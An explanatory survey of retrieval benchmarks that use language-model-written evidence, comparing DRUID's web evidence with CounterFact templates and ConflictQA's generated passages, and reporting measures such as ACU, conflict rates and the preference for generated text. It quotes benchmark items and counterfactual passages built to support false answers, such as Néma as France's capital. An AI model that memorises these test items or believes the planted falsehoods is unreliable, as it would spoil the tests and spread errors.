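# Documents written by language models in retrieval benchmarks: how realistic they are, and how signs of their origin affect test results

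## How retrieval benchmarks get their evidence

A retrieval benchmark is a set of questions, documents and correct answers that researchers use to test how well an AI system finds and uses text. Most of the systems tested use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component looks through a collection of documents and a language model answers from the results. RAG lets the model use material that was not in its training data, such as a company's internal rules or this morning's news. Many benchmarks use Wikipedia articles and news stories, while others use documents that a language model wrote for the test. Using such documents casts some doubt on the scores, because they may differ from what a search engine would return and may contain signs that a model wrote them.

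### From query to answer

The retriever searches the collection of passages. One common kind of retriever is a model that converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and ranks the passages by how closely their lists match the query's. The reader is the language model that receives the question and the top few passages and writes the answer. *RAGEval* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), for example, compared nine language models as readers and gave each one the top five results. The passages a system receives or finds in this way are its evidence.

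A wrong answer can come from the retriever, which may miss the relevant passage, or from the reader, which may receive the passage and still answer from what it learned in training. To study the reader alone, researchers often skip the search and supply evidence they have prepared. They then measure context utilisation, which is how far the reader's answer moves towards the one the evidence supports. The results depend heavily on how the researchers prepared the evidence.

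### One claim, three kinds of evidence

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues built DRUID, a dataset of 1,329 claims, to test readers on text from the web (*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2024). The reader has to judge each claim from a piece of evidence. One example is "Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala." The cay belongs to a cluster of islands in the Gulf of Honduras that Belize, Honduras and Guatemala all claim.

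Template evidence is a fixed sentence pattern filled with a fact, true or altered. Much of it goes back to CounterFact, a collection that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Each of its 21,919 records pairs a subject and a relation with a true object and a false one. They built it to test whether they could edit a fact inside a model, without any retrieval. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues made 10,000 prompts from CounterFact facts, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and traced how the model came to continue with Google or with Apple. With a template, the supporting evidence for the cay would repeat the claim word for word, and the refuting evidence would read "Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Belize." The template has room for only one true object, so it leaves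 out the dispute.

Generated evidence is text that a language model writes for the test. ConflictQA, the dataset of Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, shows the usual recipe:

1. The researchers ask a model a question without any documents, and have it write out its answer with some background.
2. They replace the answer with another of the same type (one person for another, say) and ask ChatGPT to make up a passage in support of the replacement.
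3. A further model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checks that each passage supports its answer.
4. The first model then reads its own background text and answers again. If the answer changes, the question drops out, since the model's memory of the fact was not firm.

One passage from this process calls Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing the French government's official website and a royal palace in the city. A hypothetical passage of the same kind about Sapodilla Cay would open by stating that the cay is Guatemalan, cite a government register, and add a line or two about the harbour. Xie and colleagues had whole passages written because the older method, swapping one name for another, produced text that contradicted itself. For example, when London replaced Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA, the text still placed the Washington Monument there.

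Retrieved evidence is what a search system returns from an existing collection. Hagström and colleagues sent each claim to Google and Bing, took the top 20 results from each, and cut the pages into chunks of at most 200 words. They then picked the best chunks with a reranker, a model that scores passages against a query more finely than the search engine does, and joined up to three from the same page. For Sapodilla Cay, this produced fragments of a court document. In them, Guatemala asks permission to intervene in a case that Belize brought against Honduras in November 2022. Guatemala also claims the islands, while Belize maintains that they have been part of its territory since the early nineteenth century. No sentence settles who owns the cay. The dataset's label for the passage is "insufficient-neutral", so the right response is to withhold a verdict, which would never be the right response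 to the template sentence or the invented paragraph.

### Why researchers generate documents

Two search engines and a reranker found the court document, and people then labelled it. For DRUID, two annotators judged whether each of 5,490 pieces of evidence was relevant and, if it was, chose one of six possible stances towards the claim. On the part of the dataset that covers territorial disputes, their agreement was 0.53, where 1 is perfect.

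Generated evidence has a label before it is written, because the prompt specifies which answer the text should support. In one prompt, *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for how RAG systems handle uncertainty, gives a model a real document, a question and the correct answer, and asks for a plausible wrong answer and a fake document supporting it. The fake document should look like a newspaper or government report and contradict the original. If the model has followed the prompt, nobody needs to read the fake document to label it.

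The same technique can produce situations that rarely occur naturally. Thousands of fluent passages supporting false answers would be hard to find on the web, but Xie and colleagues used the ConflictQA recipe to get 7,947 usable examples for ChatGPT from one set of questions. In other fields the documents exist but are hard for researchers to obtain. Zhu and colleagues point to medicine, law and finance, where privacy rules limit collection and annotation needs paid experts. In their method, a model summarises a few sample documents into a list of fields, experts refine the list, rules and a model fill it with invented values, and GPT-4o turns the values into a document such as a patient record. Their dataset has 6,711 questions in Chinese and English.

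Cost also limits the size of a test. According to *SFBench* (2026), most human-made test sets contain only enough examples to detect differences between systems, whereas a machine can keep producing more. The paper warns that some of the extra examples will be flawed, because a model writing from memory will include its own errors.

Generated questions and generated evidence are easy to confuse because both are called "synthetic", but a benchmark can have generated questions without generated evidence. For *LiveRAG* (2025), a model wrote the questions and answers based on ordinary web pages.

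### Keeping the reader's memory out of the test

Another reason to invent documents, and the one recent benchmark papers emphasize most, is that a model may already know the answers from training. A reader model that learned in training where Apple has its headquarters can answer that question correctly without using the document. For *Construction of a Japanese RAG Benchmark Using Synthetic Documents on Non-existent Entities*, Li, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model write about things that do not exist. The model imitated real Wikipedia entries, satirical news stories, product reviews and company rules. People then removed any document that dealt with something real, contradicted known facts or was incoherent. An earlier version, presented in Japanese as *実在しないエンティティや出来事に関する合成文書を用いたRAGベンチマークの構築* (2025), had 161 documents and 561 questions.

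One of the surviving documents describes a drone that carries up to 30 kg of rice in sacks. A question asks how many drones are needed to move 150 kg at once. To reach the answer, five, a model has to divide by the drone's capacity, a figure that no training corpus contained. When the researchers withheld the documents, the models they tested got almost nothing right, except by luck on questions with two options. Those models were from 2024, but *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same pattern in newer work on the fictional world of Aventuria. Without retrieval, scores stayed close to the minimum, and the few correct answers were about facts that are also true in the real world, such as the stilt roots of mangroves.

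Li and colleagues needed a model because they thought it unrealistic to have people write so many documents. Three native Japanese speakers wrote the smaller *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) by hand, with invented companies and products. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, 2026) instead uses real scientific papers recent enough that models are unlikely to have learned them.

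Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, define knowledge leakage as the share of questions a model answers correctly without any documents. The gain from supplying the right documents is what retrieval can still contribute, and a good benchmark has low leakage and a large gain. Leakage grows over time as a published benchmark's questions and documents, including invented documents, enter training data.

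SeedRG creates replacements for leaked questions by changing the names in an existing benchmark. For each question, a model maps out the chain of facts that leads to the answer, then replaces every entity in the question, answer and documents with an unfamiliar one of the same type. For example, a question about the singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band becomes one about the singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony. The pipeline then checks that the chain of facts still has the same structure, and asks a model the new question three times without documents. If any reply contains the answer, the pipeline starts again with other names. The process can be repeated as often as needed to replace questions that leak.

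The table gives GPT-5's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several documents, and on two sets derived from it.

| Questions | No documents | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Original HotpotQA | .500 | .838 |
| New ones, written by a model from an example | .190 | .690 |
| SeedRG | .014 | .432 |

Leakage almost disappears, at .014, or one question out of 74. But GPT-5 also did much worse when given the right documents, falling from 62 correct answers to 32. Liu and colleagues argue that SeedRG preserves difficulty because the chains of facts keep their structure. Some of the fall is expected, since memory had helped GPT-5 on the original questions even when it had the documents. The swapped text may also be harder to follow, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. The new questions do spread retrieval methods further apart. With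 GPT-5 as reader, four methods that had scored within three points of one another on the original set were now up to 18 points apart. The best of them got 35 questions right, three more than GPT-5 got when given the correct documents, which gives some idea of the noise in a test of 74 questions.

SeedRG keeps the original structure, which addresses a common weakness of tests with fictional content. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that some earlier studies compared scores on a fictitious dataset with scores on a different, factual one. A lower score on the fictitious dataset could mean that the reader model couldn't rely on memorized facts, or just that the questions were harder.

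### Perplexity, knowledge conflicts and shortcuts

Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a particular language model. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model is given "Geoffrey Hinton is employed" and assigns "by" a probability of 0.5 and then "Google" 0.125, the product is 0.0625 and its square root is 0.25. The perplexity of the two tokens is 1/0.25 = 4, the same as if each had been picked from four equally likely tokens. If "BBC", with a probability of 0.005, replaces "Google", the perplexity rises to 20. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, whether or not it is true. The numbers here are made up, but the sentence about the BBC is a real CounterFact item, and Hagström and colleagues found template evidence far less predictable to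 models than the other two kinds.

The BBC sentence also creates a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between a document and what the reader learned in training. Two documents can also conflict with each other, as submissions from Belize and Guatemala would. Some benchmarks create conflicts on purpose, while in others they arise by accident. One document that Li and colleagues threw out described an invented metal with atomic number 79, which is gold's number. Asked to name element 79, a reader that has learned this fact might answer gold, while one that has not would copy the invented name from the document and be scored as correct. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when a model invented a guitarist for a band called The Echoes. A real band had that name, and the reader named its actual guitarist.

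A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in a dataset without being what the test is meant to measure. The *URAG* prompt shows how one could arise, because the real document supports the correct answer and the document the model wrote supports the wrong one. If a test shows a reader both documents, the reader can choose the correct answer by distrusting whatever sounds like a language model, without weighing what either document says. This requires only a sign of origin, meaning any feature of a document or its metadata that indicates a language model produced it. Hagström and colleagues report that the generated passages in ConflictQA contain such signs in several places. One passage begins "Michael Figgis is indeed the composer of The Nose", as though confirming an answer someone had just proposed.

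### Two questions about validity

A benchmark score is valid if it measures the intended ability and carries over to real use. When language models write the evidence, validity depends on how realistic the documents are and whether signs of their origin affect the results.

Results on generated evidence may not hold for real retrieval. A reader model that follows the passage about Néma will accept a fluent paragraph that answers the question in its first sentence, but it may behave quite differently with the court document on Sapodilla Cay.

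A system may be able to score well by reacting to signs of a document's origin instead of its content. Its score could then drop if those signs were removed, or if true statements carried them as often as false ones. The same concern applies to retrievers, some of which rank generated text above human-written text with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias.

A benchmark can have realistic documents and still let signs of their origin affect its results, and removing those signs doesn't make the documents realistic. Without any trace of ChatGPT, the Néma passage would still state its answer more plainly than most web pages would. A benchmark made entirely of pages from the live web, some of them written by language models, would be realistic. But if the generated pages held most of the false answers, a reader could pick the right side by spotting those pages, without weighing the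 arguments.

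## Comparing benchmark evidence with evidence from the web

Hagström and colleagues built DRUID to compare retrieved evidence with artificial evidence. They measured the same features in DRUID, in CounterFact's template sentences and in ConflictQA's passages, many of which were generated, and tested two models on all three. In their paper, published at the ACL conference in July 2025, they conclude that artificial datasets exaggerate features that are rare in retrieved text, and that this inflates results on context utilisation. The differences in the text are large and mostly well supported. The inflation depends on the kind of evidence and on the prompt.

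### Building DRUID

Of DRUID's 1,329 claims, 1,105 come from six fact-checking outlets that cover US politics, science, India, Sri Lanka and Northern Ireland, among other subjects. The other 224 concern territorial disputes, such as the one over Sapodilla Cay. Hagström and colleagues balanced true, false and half-true claims as far as the available claims allowed. They also included claims from before and after 2023, so that some would probably be too recent for the models to have seen in training.

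Each claim has up to five pieces of evidence. One is the fact-checker's summary of its article. The rest come from the Google and Bing search described earlier, one from each of the web pages that the reranker scored highest. The researchers tried to include at least two pieces older than the claim, to imitate a situation in which nobody has checked it yet. They limited each piece to 300 words. They also deleted sentences that nearly repeated the claim, because the reranker otherwise tended to pick passages that did little more than restate it.

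The annotators' agreement across the whole dataset was 0.71. A larger collection, DRUID+, has 48,517 claim-evidence pairs, with up to 40 pieces of evidence per claim, and includes search results ranked below the top few.

Half of the evidence in DRUID, 2,730 pieces, was relevant but insufficient to settle the claim. Another 1,760 pieces refuted their claim, 909 supported it and 91 were irrelevant. CounterFact and ConflictQA have no insufficient evidence. The insufficient share may be higher in ordinary search results, because about 17% of DRUID's pieces are fact-checkers' summaries, which the researchers took directly from the fact-checking sites. If every summary supported or refuted its claim, 60% of the remaining pieces were insufficient.

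### Length, overlap and hedging

The table gives averages for the three datasets. "Names" are named entities such as people, places and organisations.

| | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of evidence, in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Share of the claim's words found in the evidence | 93% | 76% | 66% |
| Share of the claim's names found in the evidence | 75% | 69% | 56% |
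| Evidence containing a hedging word | 0.06% | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B | 173 | 7.6 | 16 |

CounterFact differs from web evidence on almost every measure, because its evidence is the claim with at most one name changed. ConflictQA is closer to web evidence, but its passages name more of the people and places in the claim. Hagström and colleagues call evidence implicit when it leaves those names out and the reader has to work out the connection. Llama's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts a text, is also about half as high on ConflictQA's passages as on web text, and ten times higher on template sentences.

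Some of these gaps come from how DRUID was built. Its claims are twice as long as those in the other datasets, so they contain more words and names that may not appear in the evidence. Deleting near-repetitions of the claim reduced the overlap further, and the 300-word limit affects the length of the evidence. ConflictQA and DRUID barely differ on Jaccard similarity, at 0.09 and 0.12. This measure is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

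The difference in hedging is harder to dismiss. DRUID's evidence is more than twice as likely as ConflictQA's to contain a hedging word but only about 30% longer, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference. DRUID's evidence also varies more in length. Because some of ConflictQA's passages come from Wikipedia, its averages may understate how much generated text differs from evidence from the web.

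### Conflicts with the model's own answer

To find knowledge conflicts, Hagström and colleagues first asked a model about each claim without showing it any evidence. They counted a conflict when the model answered True and the evidence refuted the claim, or when it answered False and the evidence supported the claim. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, they compared conflict rates of 97.41% on CounterFact, 71.16% on ConflictQA and 58.09% on DRUID, and concluded that conflicts are less common in real use.

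Of those three rates, the ones for CounterFact and DRUID are for supporting evidence, and the one for ConflictQA is for refuting evidence. The full results allow a fairer comparison, and the last column here combines them.

| Dataset | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.41% | 2.59% | 50% |
| ConflictQA | 28.83% | 71.16% | 50% |
| DRUID | 58.09% | 7.10% | 24% |

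CounterFact and ConflictQA pair every claim with one supporting and one refuting passage. Whether the model answers True or False, one of the two contradicts it, so the combined rate has to be about 50%. Both datasets were designed to produce conflicts. CounterFact's claims are false, so a model that has learned the facts rejects them, and the supporting sentence then contradicts it. ConflictQA's claims are the answers an older model, Llama 2 7B, gave from memory, and the refuting passages argue against them. In DRUID, 653 of the 2,669 pieces of evidence with a clear stance (24%) contradicted Llama. Conflicts are therefore about half as common in DRUID, and the conclusion still holds.

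Even 24% may overstate how often retrieved evidence contradicts something the model has learned. For about 80% of the evidence with a clear stance, Llama had called the claim false before it saw the evidence, so many of its conflicts with supporting evidence may reflect a tendency to answer False.

Retrieved documents conflict with one another fairly often. For 451 of DRUID's 1,329 claims, at least one piece of evidence supports the claim and another refutes it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, while *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites 57.2% for real questions. These figures depend on how many documents the researchers collect and what they count as a contradiction.

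### The ACU score

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts in a model's confidence. Hagström and colleagues therefore introduced a score, accumulated context usage (ACU), based on the probabilities a model gives to the answers True, False and None. None means the model is unsure or cannot tell.

Let P₀ be the probability of an answer without evidence and P₁ its probability with evidence. The change is then scaled by the room there was for it:

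- if the probability rises, ΔP = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀)
- if the probability falls, ΔP = (P₁ − P₀) / P₀

Each answer also has a desired direction D, which is +1 if the evidence should make it more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. The score is the average over the three answers:

ACU = [D(True) × ΔP(True) + D(False) × ΔP(False) + D(None) × ΔP(None)] / 3

Suppose the evidence refutes a claim, so False should rise and True and None should fall. True falls from 0.6 to 0.3, a relative change of −0.3/0.6 = −0.5, which contributes +0.5 because True should fall. False rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and contributes 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. None stays at 0.1 and contributes nothing. The ACU is the total divided by three, 0.93/3 ≈ 0.31.

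The paper's results leave out the division by three, so they range from −3 to 3 and this example would score 0.93. The scaling also gives a lot of weight to unlikely answers. In one CounterFact example, evidence that a Danish organisation has its headquarters in Copenhagen lowered Llama's probability for the false claim from 0.14 to 0.01. That 13-point fall contributed about twice as much to the score as a 15-point rise in the probability of the right answer.

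### Supporting and refuting evidence

The second model was Pythia 6.9B, an older open model that researchers often use to study how language models work. These are the average scores on the scale from −3 to 3, for evidence with a clear stance.

| Dataset | Llama, supporting | Llama, refuting | Pythia, supporting | Pythia, refuting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 | −0.30 |
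| ConflictQA | 1.65 | −0.22 | 1.75 | −0.66 |
| DRUID | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

On both artificial datasets, the models followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence. On DRUID, Llama did the opposite. Pythia still favoured supporting evidence there, but by a much smaller margin than on ConflictQA.

Llama's answers show the same drop for supporting evidence, without the complications of the score. It answered True for 96% of the supporting passages in ConflictQA, 74% in CounterFact and only 55% in DRUID. A developer who tested this model on ConflictQA would expect it to accept nearly every passage that supports a claim, but it would not accept almost half of them when given retrieved evidence. Hagström and colleagues suggest that ConflictQA's high scores come from how it was made, since Llama 2 wrote the claims and language models wrote some of the supporting passages to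 match.

Llama's high score on DRUID's refuting evidence mostly reflects greater confidence in answers it had already given. Without evidence, it correctly called 1,614 of the 1,760 refuted claims false, and with evidence slightly fewer, 1,528. Unlike the other two datasets, DRUID can also test whether a model withholds a verdict. On 2,045 pieces of insufficient evidence, Llama's None answers rose from 27 to 1,226. Pythia gave that answer only 20 times.

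A negative score means a model moved away from the side the evidence takes, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion. They rarely saw it on DRUID. On ConflictQA, refuting passages cut the number of claims Llama called false from 2,313 to 1,048, out of 8,023, but they also halved the number it called true, from 5,709 to 2,826. Llama had mostly switched to answering None, and the score counts a rise in None as a mistake when the evidence refutes the claim.

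"None" was sometimes a sensible answer. ConflictQA was originally a set of questions with passages supporting competing answers, and Hagström and colleagues turned the answers into claims. A passage supporting one answer then counted as refuting the claim made from the other, even when both could be true. In one such passage, Canada's women's field hockey team "plays football as well", which doesn't refute the claim that it plays field hockey. In another, a George Rankin was a soldier and politician, which doesn't refute the claim that he was a lawyer. Some of the apparent repulsion therefore comes from the labels. DRUID avoids this problem because people checked each piece of evidence against its claim.

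The overall ranking of the datasets depended on the prompt. Hagström and colleagues tried about 21 prompts on 390 samples from DRUID and kept the best-performing ones, which contained three worked examples. With these examples, Llama's average over all types of evidence was higher on DRUID (0.84) than on CounterFact (0.74) or ConflictQA (0.71). With a plain prompt without examples, the average was lowest on DRUID, at 0.34, compared with 0.57 on CounterFact and 0.56 on ConflictQA. These results don't support a general claim that artificial evidence inflates context utilisation. There is better support for the narrower finding that Llama accepted supporting evidence far more readily when it was artificial.

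### Which features of a text matter

Hagström and colleagues also checked whether single features of a text, such as its length or perplexity, predicted how far a model followed it. On ConflictQA, the strongest predictor was the share of the claim's words that the supporting evidence repeated. On DRUID, that share was a weak predictor, as were most other features. In both datasets, Llama was somewhat less likely to follow refuting evidence when it was long. References to outside sources made little difference.

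The source of the evidence mattered more than most features of its text. Both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a later summary of the work, attributes this to the direct and assertive language of fact-checks. Features of the text could have this effect in combination even if each has little effect alone.

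In a follow-up study, *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) tracked the influence of such features during the training of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. During supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models came to favour evidence that was short, predictable and similar to the question. This happened on DRUID as well as on two artificial datasets, so weak correlations in a finished model don't mean that these features have no influence. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers had a less consistent effect on DRUID. The smallest Llama model had an accuracy of 0.8 to 0.9 on the artificial datasets and about 0.5 on DRUID, where guessing among three answers would give 0.33.

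### Weaknesses of the comparison

Much of the evidence in DRUID already gives the verdict. About 41% of the pieces come from fact-checking sites, compared with 14% in DRUID+, and half date from after the claim. One piece about carbon dioxide describes its claim "as accurately claimed in recent social media posts". A reader can copy that verdict without weighing any evidence. A search about a new rumour would return fewer such pages, so checking claims in DRUID is probably easier than checking a claim for the first time. The ready-made verdicts could also explain more simply why the models trust fact-checks.

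The three datasets differ in their claims as well as their evidence. DRUID's claims are longer and concern politics, health and viral posts, while the other two use simple facts such as a person's employer. If Llama does worse on DRUID, the claims may be part of the reason. Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis of text features is also correlational. Experiments that keep the claim fixed and change only the passage can separate the effect of the evidence from that of the claim.

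All of this concerns one task, judging claims. Hagström and colleagues checked whether converting CounterFact to that task had changed how Pythia handled it. Reassuringly, switching off certain parts of the model had much the same effect when it judged a claim as when it completed a sentence. But without evidence, Pythia labelled 5,957 of the 10,000 false claims true, even though this version of CounterFact uses facts that Pythia had memorised. A true-or-false question may not reveal which facts a model this weak has memorised.

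### CUB: more models and techniques

Results from two small models are also weak evidence about readers in general. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. They compared seven techniques for making a reader rely more on relevant evidence or less on irrelevant evidence. Some techniques change the prompt or retrain the model, while others adjust its internal workings or the way it picks each word.

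The benchmark uses CounterFact, DRUID and Natural Questions, which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages. Each dataset has relevant, conflicting and irrelevant evidence. With relevant or conflicting evidence, a model scores 1 if it gives the answer the evidence supports and 0 otherwise. With irrelevant evidence, it scores 1 for keeping the answer it would have given without evidence.

Three of the techniques raised every model's score on CounterFact's conflicting evidence to nearly perfect, unless it was nearly perfect already. None produced comparable gains on the other two datasets. The best combination of model and technique averaged 100% across relevant and conflicting evidence in CounterFact, but only 74% in both Natural Questions and DRUID. Someone who tested a technique only on CounterFact could easily think it had solved the problem.

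Differences other than the realism of the text also contribute to the gap. For Natural Questions, the researchers made the conflicting evidence by swapping names in Wikipedia passages, so it is partly artificial. In DRUID, the conflicting category includes insufficient evidence, for which the right answer is None, so lower scores there partly reflect whether a model can withhold a verdict. DRUID's test set also has only about 17 irrelevant items, too few for firm conclusions about that category.

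Larger models generally did better on Natural Questions and DRUID but worse on CounterFact. Hagström and colleagues suggest that a single template sentence is not enough to override a large model's firmer memory. Training to follow instructions may be another reason. Among the Qwen models, which came in three sizes, size was almost uncorrelated with following conflicting CounterFact evidence (−0.01), while instruction training was negatively correlated with it (−0.36). The oldest models in the benchmark lack such training. In either case, a developer who uses template evidence to choose a reader could rank the models in the wrong order.

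CUB supports DRUID's finding about text features. When no technique was added, no feature of the evidence correlated with the score more strongly than about 0.2. CUB left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it gives little guidance on many of the systems in use now.

### Contradictions that Wikipedia editors found

Real documents can contradict each other without anyone planning it. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) collected such cases for *WikiContradict* from Wikipedia articles that editors had tagged as inconsistent. They checked 261 tags and found only 130 valid. From those they made 253 test items, each with a question, two passages and two answers. Annotating one tag took about 30 minutes.

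Some of the contradictions are obvious. In one case, three monks know the secret recipe for Chartreuse according to one passage, and two according to the other. But 36% are implicit. For the sinking of the Lusitania, one passage gives the number of survivors and the other gives 1,959 people aboard and 1,195 deaths, so a reader has to subtract to notice that the numbers conflict. Swapping one name for another in a sentence doesn't create this kind of implicit contradiction.

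Hou and colleagues had people judge the answers of five models from 2023 and 2024 on 48 items. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both possibilities and did not favour either. When the models saw one passage, they answered correctly at least 83% of the time. With both passages, no model exceeded 10.4%, and most answers relied on only one of them. Telling the models to look out for contradictions raised the score of the best one, Llama 3 70B, from 10.4% to 43.8%, with most of the gain on the obvious cases.

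On the full set, with a language model as judge, Llama 3 70B got 55.9% of explicit contradictions right and 28.3% of implicit ones. A benchmark made only of explicit contradictions would have overstated this model's performance. Asking only whether two passages conflict is also a poor test. GPT-4 found the contradiction in about 88% of cases, but after people had edited the passages to agree, it identified only 44% of them as consistent and wrongly reported conflicts in the rest.

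### Newer models

Studies from 2026 reuse some of this material with stronger models, though none repeats the full comparison with DRUID. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which can search and use other tools over many steps. In one test, they took questions from ConflictQA and WikiContradict and supplied two passages with contradictory answers. The GPT-5 agent scored 58.4% when the passages agreed and 3.2% when they conflicted. All four agents with results on this test lost more than 30 percentage points.

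For the other part, the agents worked on long search tasks in which conflicts could arise naturally. The researchers picked questions on which the underlying model was confident but wrong. On one benchmark, the GPT-5 agent scored 20 points lower on these questions than on others, but on the other two, the difference was within the margin of error. An agent running on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did better on the conflict questions in two of the three benchmarks.

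These results do not establish that supplied conflicts exaggerate the problem. In the search tasks, the questions with conflicts were different from those without, so differences in difficulty may account for the mixed results. The supplied conflicts also combine ConflictQA's passages with Wikipedia text, so one cannot tell from the totals whether generated evidence caused the losses. An agent that picked one of two passages at random would score far above 3.2% if one of them held the expected answer, so the choice of questions or the scoring probably contributed to the drop.

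Newer reader models still have trouble with contradictions in real web pages. In *ConflictScore*, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting passages from Google on 100 contested questions. They measured the share of statements in each answer that some passages supported and others opposed. An answer can avoid such statements by acknowledging both sides. The share was 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and asking for a balanced answer lowered it by only about one percentage point. The measure differs from WikiContradict's, but a simple instruction evidently doesn't solve the problem.

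*A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (Yu, Heyman and colleagues, 2026) ran seven open models with up to 72 billion parameters on DRUID to test whether adding text such as explanations to the evidence helps. It left out claims with insufficient evidence, which removes one of the main differences between DRUID and artificial datasets. Even if a larger model did well on the remaining claims, a developer would learn little about how it handles insufficient evidence, which makes up the other half of what a search returns.

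Artificial conflicts can match natural ones. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for company search systems, compared five models on 27 naturally occurring conflicts and 282 artificial ones. The models recognised conflicts about equally often in both sets (a difference of 0.038) and followed instructions almost equally well. Their answers were somewhat less faithful to the evidence on the artificial conflicts, so the artificial test was slightly harder. With only 27 natural conflicts, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, the results suggest that the quality of artificial evidence depends on how it is made, and that CounterFact's single sentences are a poor guide to what a more careful method can produce.

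## Experiments on which passages models believe

Controlled experiments keep the question fixed and change the passage, which helps identify the features that lead a model to follow it. Comparisons of whole datasets cannot isolate these features. In early experiments, models readily followed fluent generated passages, even when they were also given a retrieved passage with the right answer. Later experiments suggest that models respond to how well a passage fits the question, how plausible it is and what the prompt tells them to trust. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a language model having written the text.

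### Swapped names and coherent passages

Before 2023, studies that swapped a name in a passage found that models mostly kept to what they had learned in training. Xie and colleagues compared this method with their own, in which ChatGPT writes the whole passage. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 tended to keep their original answers when only a name had been swapped, but usually changed them when given a coherent generated passage.

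The memorisation ratio is the number of answers that match the model's memory, divided by the number that match either its memory or the opposing passage. Xie and colleagues calculated it on two sets of questions, including PopQA, which asks for simple facts. With two generated passages contradicting the model's memory and none supporting it, the ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2.

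Both kinds of passage were generated, since Xie and colleagues swapped the names in text that each model had written from memory. Trust in generated text therefore can't explain the difference. Lower coherence in the swapped passages can explain it, since a swapped passage may contradict itself, as the one about London did. Directness may also contribute, because ChatGPT was told to argue for the false answer.

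The models were less easily swayed when they also saw a passage supporting their own answer. With one passage on each side, GPT-4's ratio on PopQA rose to 65.4%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with what the model has learned. On PopQA, the bias was weak or absent in the other seven models, none of which exceeded 60%. ChatGPT, at 43%, chose the opposing passage slightly more often than the supporting one. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, two small open models, Llama 2 7B (84.5%) and Vicuna 7B (87.0%), showed a stronger bias than GPT-4 (72.8%). The model had also written the supporting passage itself, so a preference for familiar wording could produce the same result.

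The order of the passages strongly affected some models. On PopQA, Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33.3% when its own passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. Later experiments therefore had to randomise the order or test both orders.

### One generated and one retrieved passage

Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, set generated text directly against retrieved text. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models served as both writers and readers. The questions came from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and went through a strict selection:

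1. A retriever supplied the top-ranked Wikipedia passage for the question, and a model wrote another passage of about the same length, roughly 100 words.
2. The reader answered the question twice, once from each passage alone. Tan and colleagues kept the question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage, so that they could trace where it came from.
3. They then kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct.
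4. The reader answered again with both passages in random order, and they checked which of its earlier answers it repeated.

About a fifth of the questions were kept. The reader had already answered each of these correctly when given only the right passage, so it only had to choose that passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each model read passages it had written.

| Model | Natural Questions, generated passage right | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, generated passage right | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right |
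|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91% | 18% | 95% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 15% | 94% | 19% |
| Llama 2 13B | 90% | 19% | 92% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 71% | 22% | 81% | 22% |

To express the preference as one number, let G be the share of answers that match the generated passage's answer and R the share that match the retrieved passage's. The score is

DiffGR = (G − R) / (G + R),

which runs from −1 (always retrieved) to 1 (always generated). On one set of questions where only the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 had a G of 67.8% and an R of 12.9%. Its DiffGR was 54.9/80.7 ≈ 0.68, while a perfect reader would have scored −1.

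These error rates do not apply to ordinary questions. Where only the retrieved passage was right, the writer had stated a wrong answer clearly enough for the reader to repeat it.

### Possible causes of the preference

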